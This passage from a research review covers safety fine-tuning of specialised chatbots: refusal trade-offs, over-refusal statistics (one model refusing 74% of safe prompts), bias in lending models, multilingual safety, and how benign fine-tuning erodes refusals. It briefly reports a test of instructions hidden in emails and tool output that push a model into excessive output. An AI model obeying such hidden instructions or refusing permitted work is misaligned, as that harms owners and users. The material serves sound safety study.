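| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, thinking on, before training | 25.8 | 8.0 |
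| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, thinking on, after training | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |

The scores for the three closed models come from Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* summary of its 2025 tests, and all three models are now old. The scores still show how widely developers differ in balancing resistance to misuse against refusal of harmless requests. After training, Lightning was about as hard to misuse as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused far fewer harmless requests.

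With thinking off, training cut Lightning's risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, a larger improvement than with thinking on. But the trained model with thinking off was still riskier than the original with thinking on, so an organisation that did the safety training and then turned thinking off to get faster answers would end up with a riskier model than it started with.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the chatbot. Suppose it receives 10 dangerous requests a month and 1,000 harmless ones that look similar. If the scores carried over directly, the training would prevent about one harmful answer a month and cause the chatbot to refuse 45 more harmless requests. A developer might well accept that if the harmful answer would help someone make a weapon, but it seems a poor trade-off for a broadband help desk.

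### Refusing part of a topic

Many organisations need a chatbot that helps with some requests on a subject and refuses others. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor that should explain how an election works but refuse to write propaganda aimed at a particular group of voters. The team, from the company Multiverse Computing, points out that standard safety categories cannot express such a policy. The elections category in Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, covers only false information about electoral systems, so it would miss a message that is accurate but manipulative.

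They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba that refused only 9.47% of their manipulative political prompts. For training data, they generated about 40,000 such prompts, starting with subtopics, then choosing particular aims within them, and then writing requests from different imagined users. They added an instruction to refuse, had Qwen itself write the refusals, and checked them with the guard model WildGuard.

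Qwen failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.88% of the prompts on the first attempt. Discarding those prompts could remove the requests that are hardest for the model to refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues retried them with progressively firmer instructions, which left only 0.20% without a refusal.

Training on these refusals alone raised the refusal rate on manipulative political prompts to 84.75%. It also raised over-refusal on XSTest's 250 safe prompts from 2% to 74%. This version, which the team calls "a blunt refusal machine", had learned to refuse the political prompts without learning what was wrong with them.

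The remedy was to add harmless prompts and train on them differently. For harmful prompts, the team used the ordinary fine-tuning loss. For harmless ones, it penalised any departure from the original model's predictions. At each position in an answer, the penalty is

penalty = Σ *p*₀(*v*) ln( *p*₀(*v*) / *p*(*v*) ), summed over every possible next token *v*,

where *p*₀ is the probability under the original model and *p* the probability under the model being trained. The penalty is zero when the two agree. Suppose the original model would begin its answer to a harmless question with "The" 99% of the time and "Sorry" 1% of the time. If refusal training has pushed "Sorry" up to 50%, the penalty is about 0.64, and the next training step pulls the model back towards answering.

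The most useful harmless prompts were close counterparts of the harmful ones, on the same political subject but with an acceptable aim. Adding about 5,000 of these cut wrongful refusals on 1,539 new harmless counterparts from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals of the matching harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. A tutor's developer would probably accept that trade-off, though an election authority worried about organised propaganda might not.

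Training on the model's own answers also helped. In one comparison, the team replaced harmless examples from another dataset with WildGuard-checked answers that Qwen had written to nearly identical prompts. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe answers rose modestly elsewhere. The borrowed answers had not been checked in the same way, so the checking may explain part of the improvement.

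This is good evidence that training can change which requests a model refuses within a topic, but it comes from one topic and mostly from one model. The team built a similar dataset for religion but reported no experiments with it. Training also does not settle which requests a model should refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between persuasion and legitimate political information as a choice made by whoever deploys the chatbot. They argue that such policies should be transparent, because excessive refusal could keep citizens from information they are entitled to.

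### Requests unlike the training data

No developer can collect every harmful request in advance, so safety training has to carry over to new ones. Bianchi and colleagues found that a change of grammar can weaken its effect. They trained some models on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions complied with malicious instructions more often. Models trained on an even mix of the two were safer, so a developer should phrase each kind of request in several ways.

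Testing a chatbot by asking for its views can miss unsafe behaviour. Even the LLaMA model trained without safety examples usually gave an acceptable answer when asked whether a hateful claim was true, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the same claim.

López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model only on political refusals, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three benchmarks of general harm fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Despite this apparently much better transfer, the same version refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A model that refuses most safe prompts will also refuse requests for malware, so the lower rate doesn't show that it learned to recognise harm.

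An earlier method called ThinkSafe started from the same Qwen model but trained it on general harmful prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues report that the resulting model gave unsafe answers to about 5.6% of prompts on average across the same three benchmarks, and refused only 1.2% of the safe prompts. The two teams may not have used identical test settings, but a developer who wants broad safety should probably still train on a broad range of harms and add the narrow policy on top.

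Scale reports some more encouraging evidence. It trained another Nemotron model to decline requests to profile people by traits such as religion, and found that the model also improved on tenant screening, a subject missing from the training data.

Most of these tests are fairly close to the training data. López-Ávila and colleagues took their new political prompts from an earlier version of the same generator, and they had not fully checked for near-duplicates between the training and test sets. Real users write stranger messages than a generator does, and they keep talking after the first refusal. Nvidia's documentation for Lightning states that fine-tuned models need additional testing with data from their intended use, so in practice a clinic has to write test questions based on what its patients ask.

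### Safer answers instead of refusals

In medicine, a refusal is often the wrong response to a dangerous question. A patient who has taken a double dose of a blood thinner needs to know what to watch for and when to go to hospital. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) introduces MedHarm, a set of 1,100 high-risk medical queries in ten categories. The right response to a query may be to refuse, to caution the user or to redirect them to a safer source of help. General safety training, medical fine-tuning and guard models each failed on MedHarm in different ways.

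Teaching a model more medicine does not reliably make it safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. General safety training also leaves gaps. In sample answers in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025), four off-the-shelf models tended to add a caution when responding to an ethically inappropriate healthcare request and to comply with a more dangerous one.

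One reason may be the medical data. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) examines HealthCareMagic-100k, a popular training set of about 100,000 questions from patients, with the answers they received online. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate every answer for safety from 1 to 5, with 1 the safest. Only 27.68% scored 1 or 2. Fine-tuning a chatbot on the whole set would also train it to imitate the less safe answers.

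The criteria help to explain why so many answers did badly. They cover harmful advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence, unlicensed medical practice, misinformation, and bias or stigma. A doctor who names a likely illness after reading two sentences from a patient may be doing the job reasonably well, but a chatbot that copies the doctor's confidence lacks the training and licence to justify it.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite 45,000 of the unsafe answers, instructing it to remove the risks while avoiding needless refusals and keeping helpful information. Clinicians then reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten answers, which became the safety portion of the training data. Their review matters because the same model had both graded and rewritten the answers, and it may well be biased towards its own style. Bianchi and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to make a small model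 refuse obviously malicious requests, whereas this project used tens of thousands to teach careful medical answers. The two projects had different aims and neither looked for the smallest dataset that would work, but judgement plausibly takes more examples to teach than refusal.

Two of Scale's other experiments also concern behaviour that a refusal rate doesn't measure. One deals with instructions that attackers hide in emails, support tickets or the output of software tools to make a model generate huge amounts of text and run up its owner's bill. The model should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the user's task. Scale trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which Unsloth's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt* guide describes as a 74-billion-parameter reasoning model compressed from a larger one, so this was not a base model either. After training, Bolt ignored 93% of the hidden instructions, up from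 47%. Scale AI reports that Bolt's running costs fell by more than 70% and that it lost no capability, which makes this the clearest case in Scale's work of safety training that did not make the model less useful.

The other experiment concerns overreliance, or people trusting a model's answer more than it deserves. Scale tested whether Lightning would point out that a fact needed for the answer was missing, instead of guessing. It did so 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% with thinking off. These figures compare two settings of the model, not the model before and after training, and Scale says more training would aim to close the gap. For a lending chatbot, this behaviour may matter more than anything FORTRESS measures. An applicant who leaves out an existing debt has asked nothing harmful, but could end up confident and badly wrong about how much they can afford to borrow.

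## Making a specialised model fairer

A lending chatbot can refuse every request for help with fraud and still treat applicants unfairly, for example by letting their names affect its decisions or by answering badly in their language. Developers can reduce this unfairness by changing the fine-tuning data, by training the model to refuse requests to sort people by race or religion, or by adapting it to its users' language. Each method affects only some kinds of unfairness, and general safety tests can miss the others.

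### Balanced and counterfactual training data

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its past loan decisions, and its staff approved 70% of applications from men but 50% from women with similar finances. The model will probably learn this difference, because reproducing it lowers the training loss. The bank could balance the data by leaving out some of the men's approvals until both groups have the same approval rate.

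The bank could also use counterfactual data augmentation. It copies each application, changes "Mr Daniel" to "Ms Danielle", and keeps the original decision. Training on both versions teaches the model that the decision shouldn't depend on the applicant's sex. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) lists this among the popular ways to reduce gender bias in a pretrained model before fine-tuning. However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that developers mostly tackled bias during fine-tuning, for one task or dataset at a time.

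Swapping names leaves other clues to a person's sex in place. An application may mention a career break or a women's college, and the model can learn to use these instead. In medicine, the right answer sometimes depends on sex, so an automatic swap could turn good advice about a drug in pregnancy into nonsense.

### Whether the bias comes from pretraining

Editing the fine-tuning data helps only if the bias comes from that data. In 2022 many researchers suspected that it mostly came from pretraining. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) called this the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished system. If this is right, a developer should start from a less biased model.

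They tested it on RoBERTa, a small language model that predates ChatGPT. In one experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they measured

ratio = (share of she/her biographies classified correctly) / (share of he/him biographies classified correctly).

A ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. RoBERTa was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she", a ratio of about 0.77. An employer who searched for surgeons with this model would miss more of the women. In the other experiment, RoBERTa learned to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The team measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people.

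Steed and colleagues then altered the model before fine-tuning. They used an algorithm to remove stereotyped associations, added random noise, or skipped pretraining by starting from random weights. The bias after fine-tuning hardly changed. With the associations removed, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise the male surgeons as the female ones. Even without pretraining, the model learned almost the same pattern of bias across occupations from the biographies alone, with a correlation of 0.93 with the ordinary version. For toxic comments the correlation was lower, at 0.64, so pretraining probably mattered more there.

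A statistical analysis also suggested that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the pretrained model's own bias. A 10% increase in the share of she/her biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio, while a large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with an increase of only 0.5%.

Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies barely helped. The pattern of bias before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94. Steed and colleagues point out that equal numbers do not change the contexts in which words appear. If the biographies of female surgeons describe their work differently, removing some of the men's biographies does not change that difference.

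Deleting comments that mentioned particular groups also failed to remove the bias from the pretrained model, which still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Deletion worked only when the model had no pretraining and the team deleted every mention. So the fine-tuning data explained most of the bias, but pretraining made it harder to remove by simple edits to that data. The team did not try counterfactual copies, which might work better than balancing because they put both groups in the same contexts.

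These results come from two classification tasks in English, and chatbots may behave differently. A classifier trained on 400,000 labelled biographies has far more opportunity to replace its old associations than a chatbot trained on 1,000 dialogues. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) studied models of the kind behind chatbots and adapted them only with prompts. The models' gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to was highly correlated before and after prompting, as expected, since a prompt doesn't change the weights. The choice of starting model probably matters most when the developer changes the model least.

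### Training a model to refuse to profile people

Some unfairness comes from the user's request. An employer may ask a chatbot to rank job candidates by interview score, which is ordinary work, and then to flag those who were probably born abroad. Scale AI calls the second request profiling, which means scoring, ranking or sorting people by traits the model has guessed instead of by the relevant facts.

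The company wrote 260 profiling requests for the experiments it published in December 2026, and paired each with a lawful request for the same task without the profiling. The test also includes legitimate tasks that only resemble profiling, such as ranking candidates by exam score.

Scale used reinforcement learning to train Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a finished reasoning model, with its "thinking" mode off. Training raised the share of profiling requests that Bolt declined on the first try from 8% to 59%. The trained model declined 54% in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas missing from the training data. Bolt completed 99.8% of the matching lawful requests both before and after training.

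The side effects were small. Bolt's scores for following instructions did not change beyond the margin of error. It refused slightly more harmless requests on one over-refusal test and left slightly more questions unanswered on one bias test. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186, which even a small lender could afford. Writing good test requests and a reliable grader would cost more.

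This is good evidence that a model can learn to distinguish profiling from similar lawful work. The similar result in the untrained areas suggests that it learned more than a list of forbidden tasks. But the trained model still complied with about two in five profiling requests, so an employer trying to profile candidates could often succeed on the first attempt.

A model that refuses to profile people may still make unfair decisions. For example, a bank clerk may ask for an ordinary credit assessment with no thought of the applicant's religion, and the applicant's name may affect the model's answer. A separate part of Scale's test checks for this by changing the name, a stated trait or the school on an otherwise identical file and seeing whether the decision changes. The rise from 8% to 59% concerns only explicit requests to profile.

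### A lending model that became more biased

In a September 2026 case study, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues at Lexsi Labs fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, training it for lending skill alone. Their paper, *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, introduces SafeTune, the team's software for measuring and repairing the damage such training can cause.

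Fine-tuning raised the assistant's decision-quality score from 0.341 to 0.524. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. A developer who checked just these two results would probably have been satisfied.

The assistant did much worse when the team tested it with adversarial prompts about fair lending. It refused none of them, and 95.8% of its answers justified a decision with a protected attribute such as sex or religion. The starting model had also done poorly, refusing 8.3% of the prompts and giving biased justifications in 66.7% of its answers.

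| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Fair-lending prompts refused | Biased justifications | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After repairing the weights | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After repair and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

All the lending percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 24, so the test probably had 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could easily be chance. Biased justifications rose from 16 answers to 23, which is more convincing, though a bank would want a much larger test before relying on either figure.

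The general benchmark missed the problem because general safety tests mostly contain requests that nearly any chatbot should refuse, such as those for help with weapons or malware. A prompt that invites a biased loan decision looks much like a credit analyst's normal work. Fine-tuning taught the assistant to produce loan decisions, so it presumably became more willing to produce unlawful ones too, without becoming much more willing to help with malware. The starting model's results support this explanation. It refused 91.5% of general harmful requests but only 8.3% of the lending prompts, so its refusal training had never covered fair lending well.

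Seth and colleagues tried to repair the assistant by first patching its weights to bring back refusals. They then added steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations while it writes, without changing the weights. They had traced the problem mainly to the later layers, but strong steering there made the assistant much less useful. Gentler steering in the early layers worked better and did not lower the quality of its decisions.

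After both steps, the assistant refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than the starting model had. But 83.3% of its answers to the lending prompts still contained a biased justification, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning. The team also ran a filter on the assistant's output but did not report separately how much it helped.

Restoring the model's original behaviour would not have been enough, because the original model gave biased justifications two-thirds of the time. Scale's larger improvement came from training directly on profiling requests. The two projects used different models and tests, so their figures are not comparable, but together they suggest that a lender has to train and test for the particular unfairness it wants to prevent. None of the repairs changed the 1,035 loan decisions. A lender could check those decisions for biased reasoning, or add counterfactual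 copies of them, before training a model.

### Stereotypes after coding and medical training

Bias can also change when the fine-tuning data has little to do with social groups, because every new skill alters weights that the model uses for other things too. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, proposed a way to limit such changes by choosing the training examples carefully. The developer supplies a small set of examples of the skill to be learned and a set of reference prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. The method looks for the change in weights, Δ, that will

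maximise −*g*·Δ, subject to ½ Δᵀ*F*Δ ≤ ρ.

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss on the new skill, so −*g*·Δ estimates how much the change will improve that skill. The matrix *F* measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's answers to the reference prompts. The developer sets the budget, ρ, and a second limit keeps the whole change small. In one of the team's artificial examples, *F* is 25 in one direction and 1 in another, so a step of length 0.1 uses 0.125 of the budget in the first direction but only 0.005 in the second. The method finds the best change within the budget, then selects real training examples whose combined effect comes close to it.

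The coding experiment started from a true base model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Ai2's OLMo 2. Each method selected 15% of a pool of about 20,000 programming examples. The team measured bias with StereoSet, which pairs stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of the same sentence and reports the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability. A model with no preference on average would score 50, and OLMo 2 scored 64.9 before fine-tuning.

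Choosing examples at random raised the StereoSet score by 0.54 points, and three established selection methods raised it by 1.0 to 1.2. SAFE-DRIFT raised it by 0.15 and improved coding by almost the same amount as random selection. However, each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.46 to 0.75 points. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that SAFE-DRIFT works better, and it suggests that coding data changes this kind of bias very little.

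For the medical experiment, Jung and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 and measured bias with BBQ. This test asks questions about people from different social groups, and the right answer to many of them is that there is not enough information to tell. Accuracy on BBQ fell by 7.1 points with one selection method and rose by 1.4 with another. SAFE-DRIFT raised it by 0.7 points but improved medical accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 for the other methods. When the team repeated the experiment with the same two reference tests, SAFE-DRIFT raised BBQ accuracy by 8.5 points and medical accuracy by 9.0. Such different results make it hard to say how much the method helps.

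SAFE-DRIFT is also designed to preserve the starting model's behaviour, including its faults. After training on coding, OLMo 2 still preferred the stereotype about 65% of the time. A developer who wants to reduce stereotyping below the starting model's level must train for that, just as a lender must train for fair decisions.

### Equal safety across languages

A chatbot is also unfair if it protects English speakers better than speakers of other languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how the language of harmless training data affects safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues generated 1,000 general questions and answers in English, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

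The team fine-tuned six small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It compared 357 models, counting repeats and different settings. It tested each one with 440 harmful prompts, both in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers reviewed the translated prompts and corrected any errors.

Testing a model only in English can miss safety problems in other languages. Training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on the English data left its behaviour almost unchanged, and training it in the other languages generally made it comply with fewer harmful prompts in English. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before.

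Fine-tuning in Portuguese made the smallest Gemma model less safe in both English and Portuguese. The share of harmful prompts it complied with rose from 30.2% to 72.0% in English and from 17.7% to 60.3% in Portuguese. The team used quite aggressive training settings, but with milder ones the model still complied with 36.8% of harmful prompts in English and 42.5% in Portuguese.

Other models behaved differently. The larger Llama model complied more often in English whichever language the team trained it in, but results in the other languages were mixed. The smallest Qwen model usually became less compliant, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so the training may simply have damaged it.

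Hawkins and colleagues found that in the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the local language rose more for languages with plenty of online text than for those with little. They found no significant relationship in the larger models. Part of the explanation may be that a model with a poor grasp of a language gives few useful answers in it, harmful or harmless, and becomes more capable of giving both kinds with training. Poor data could also distort the comparison. Reviewers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

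The experiments mainly cover small models, and larger ones may do better. But the results vary so much between models and languages that developers cannot safely guess how their own model will behave. They need to test it in every language its users are likely to write in, including English.

### A Swahili chatbot for mothers

For many people, the main unfairness is that chatbots work badly in their language. Jacaranda Health, based in Nairobi, runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. The service's helpdesk was soon receiving more than 1,000 messages a day, according to IDRC, the Canadian development agency that helped fund the project. In 2019 Jacaranda added software that sorted messages by urgency and sent prewritten replies.

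In 2024 Jacaranda completed UlizaLlama ("AskLlama"), a Swahili language model. Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide* reports that Jacaranda built it on Meta's Llama 3. In a submission to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, Jacaranda explained that the model has to handle Swahili, English, other Kenyan languages and Sheng, an urban slang that mixes several of them. Existing language models represented most of these poorly.

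*Demo: Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* reports that UlizaMama, Jacaranda's maternal-health version, answers more than 12,000 queries a day. An automated auditor continuously checks the quality of its answers. According to The Agency Fund, which supports Jacaranda, trained nurses take over if the service identifies a risk and speed up the woman's referral. Jacaranda also offers UlizaLlama to other organisations, which can run it on their own servers, adapt it to their subject and language, and keep their users' data private.

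AI4D, a programme that supports AI for development, credits PROMPTS with reaching three million mothers, raising attendance at prenatal check-ups by 20% and doubling the use of family planning after birth. It also reports that 90% of high-risk cases now reach hospital care.

These figures describe the whole service, including its reminders and nurses, so they do not show how much the language model contributed. A woman may attend a check-up because of a scheduled text that needed no AI. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*, a funder's account, says that the organisation's annual internal study found larger changes in behaviour than its last randomised trial. A randomised trial would be more convincing, because mothers who choose to use the service may already be more likely to seek care. To isolate the model's effect, Jacaranda could randomly assign some women to UlizaMama and others to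 the older system of prewritten replies. Clinicians could also grade UlizaMama's answers separately in Swahili, Sheng and English to check whether it serves speakers of each equally well.

Soro, a chatbot for schools in Tajikistan, scores higher on Tajik tests than Google's model of the same size. This shows that adapting an open model can narrow a performance gap between languages, but it does not show whether Tajik pupils learn more by using Soro.

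## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety

Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this clearly in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Meta's open model Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They used Meta's recommended settings for Llama and trained each model for only one pass through the data.

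The team then gave the models 330 harmful instructions of kinds that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers scored 5, the most harmful, rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly raised both shares by somewhat less.

Refusals weakened most consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes through the data did not always. Qi and colleagues worried about a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the starting model's refusals and never tests them again.

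They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful might conflict with keeping it harmless. They tested neither explanation, and later researchers have proposed several more detailed ones. Most of this research uses instruction-tuned models, but a developer who trains a base model to refuse and later fine-tunes it on new data presumably runs the same risk.

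### Which harmless data do the damage

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, producing 138 versions. Most runs used LoRA and only 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

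The effect depended heavily on the type of training data. With LoRA, Alpaca weakened refusals by that much in all 21 runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA) usually changed the rate by only a few points. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca it began to plan the robbery, but after training on the maths problems it still refused.

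Fine-tuning on maths data can also weaken safety. Training on GSM8K raised harmful compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train two small models on just 100 GSM8K problems. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3 1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama 3.2 3B stayed at about 1.1. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that whether another Llama model became safer or less safe after training on GSM8K depended on the safety test. The multilingual experiments with Gemma and Llama showed that the language of the training data can matter too.

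Medical data also vary in how much they weaken safety. MedQA's exam questions did little harm in Cao and colleagues' runs, but conversations between patients and doctors may be riskier. The clinical assistant in *SafeTune*, trained on 8,000 such conversations, refused 57.5% of harmful requests, down from 87.0%, with almost no change in medical accuracy. The two projects used different models, so the format of the data may not fully explain the difference.

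LoRA offers some protection compared with updating every weight, but not much. The original Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on general or coding instructions, it answered 34% to 59% with LoRA and 54% to 84% with full fine-tuning. Results also vary with the random seed. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but a different seed, the results typically differed by about 5 points, and by 26 in the worst case.

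### Customer support, medicine and law

Fine-tuning a chatbot for a task that seems harmless, such as booking support, can make it less safe. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages, then tested them with SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse. The average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and harmful answers became much more common.

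The damage was worst when the training messages still contained customers' personal details. In models trained on these messages, at least a tenth of the answers were harmful and also leaked personal data. Some models steered philosophical questions back to bookings, and those trained on personal details sometimes revealed customers' identifiers while doing so. Swapping the speakers' roles in the training data reduced the leaks but did not reliably get the models to refuse harmful requests again.

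Choudhari and Singh recommend removing personal data from training data, both for safety and to meet a legal duty. This is good advice, but the models trained without personal data also became less safe, so a company that follows it still has to test whether its model refuses harmful requests.

Results for other specialised models are more mixed. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, some of them medical and legal models already in wide use, and others open models fine-tuned under controlled conditions and compared with their starting models. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, but models frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others.

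This qualifies the bleaker results from Alpaca and the booking messages, which mostly concern refusals of plainly harmful requests. It also makes choosing a legal chatbot harder, because a developer could honestly report an improvement on one safety test when another would have shown a decline. Khan and colleagues argue that regulators and developers should test each fine-tuned model again in the setting where people will use it, rather than rely on tests of the starting model.

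### Toxic language in community models

Fine-tuning can also bring back abusive language. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions made by the same companies. They then used LoRA to train the instruction-tuned versions on the Dolly dataset, which contains no intentionally toxic text. Each model continued 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and a classifier counted the toxic continuations.

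| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Instruction-tuned version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The companies' own training had reduced toxicity in all four models. Fine-tuning on Dolly undid most of this improvement in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and made Gemma 2B more toxic than its base version. Llama 2's toxicity hardly changed, though its instruction-tuned version had been the most toxic of the four.

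The team also tested popular versions that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. A customer-support version of Gemma 2B produced toxic text 2.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% for Google's version. For Phi-3, the rate was 10.0% for one adaptation and 3.5% for Microsoft's version. On the most provocative prompts, a German adaptation of Llama 3.1 was less toxic than Meta's version and a Chinese one was more toxic. None of these models' pages reported safety tests, so a small business that downloaded one could not have known whether it was more or less toxic than the original.

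Hawkins and colleagues proposed a way to investigate the cause. If fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training, its toxicity should return towards that of its own base version. If the model is instead learning from the new data, different models trained on the same data should become more alike. Their figures fit learning from the new data slightly better. After fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset, all four models scored between 5.8% and 8.8% for toxicity, and Gemma 2B, whose base version was the least toxic, scored highest. This evidence covers only four models and one dataset, and toxic language may not change for the same reasons as refusals.

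### What the model still recognises

A model that refuses less may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. The refusal rate is the same in both cases. Cao and colleagues told the two cases apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token.

Before fine-tuning, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to give each request a score for harmfulness. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. To measure how well it separated the two kinds of request, they calculated

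*d*′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / (pooled standard deviation of the scores).

The separation was measured at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the answer begins. At the end of the request, every fine-tuned version had between 97% and 113% of the original separation, even a model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests.

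Just before the answer, however, versions whose refusals had weakened typically kept only 38% of the separation, compared with 87% for the others. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average score for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the bank-robbery request's score at this position fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, but was 1.01 after training on maths problems. Versions that complied with harmful requests more often had usually kept less separation (rank correlation −0.87).

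This is strong evidence against the simplest version of forgetting, in which the model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the answer causes the weaker refusals. The probe's nearly perfect performance also depended partly on which requests were tested. On requests from other collections, models with weakened refusals typically kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

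In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying the weights. They found that fine-tuning on harmless data preserves the model's internal representation of safety but disrupts the route from that representation to a refusal. The disruption was concentrated in late MLP modules, the parts of the later layers that process each token separately.

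Cao and colleagues also cite research showing that base models already encode the difference between harmful and harmless requests. This may help explain why Bianchi and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to teach LLaMA to refuse. Perhaps the training only had to connect this distinction to refusals, and because the model learned that connection quickly, it may also be easy to disturb.

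### Safety in a few directions

Another explanation is that a model's safety depends on a few directions in its weights, each a combined change to many weights, and that fine-tuning overwrites them. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety. Removing similar shares elsewhere left its abilities intact.

A few hundred training steps on harmless instructions are often enough to weaken refusals, even though an update in a random direction would barely move the weights along the few directions that affect safety. In a model with *n* weights, the expected share of a random update's squared length that falls within *d* safety directions is *d*/*n*. With 1,000 safety directions and 3 billion weights, that is one part in 3 million.

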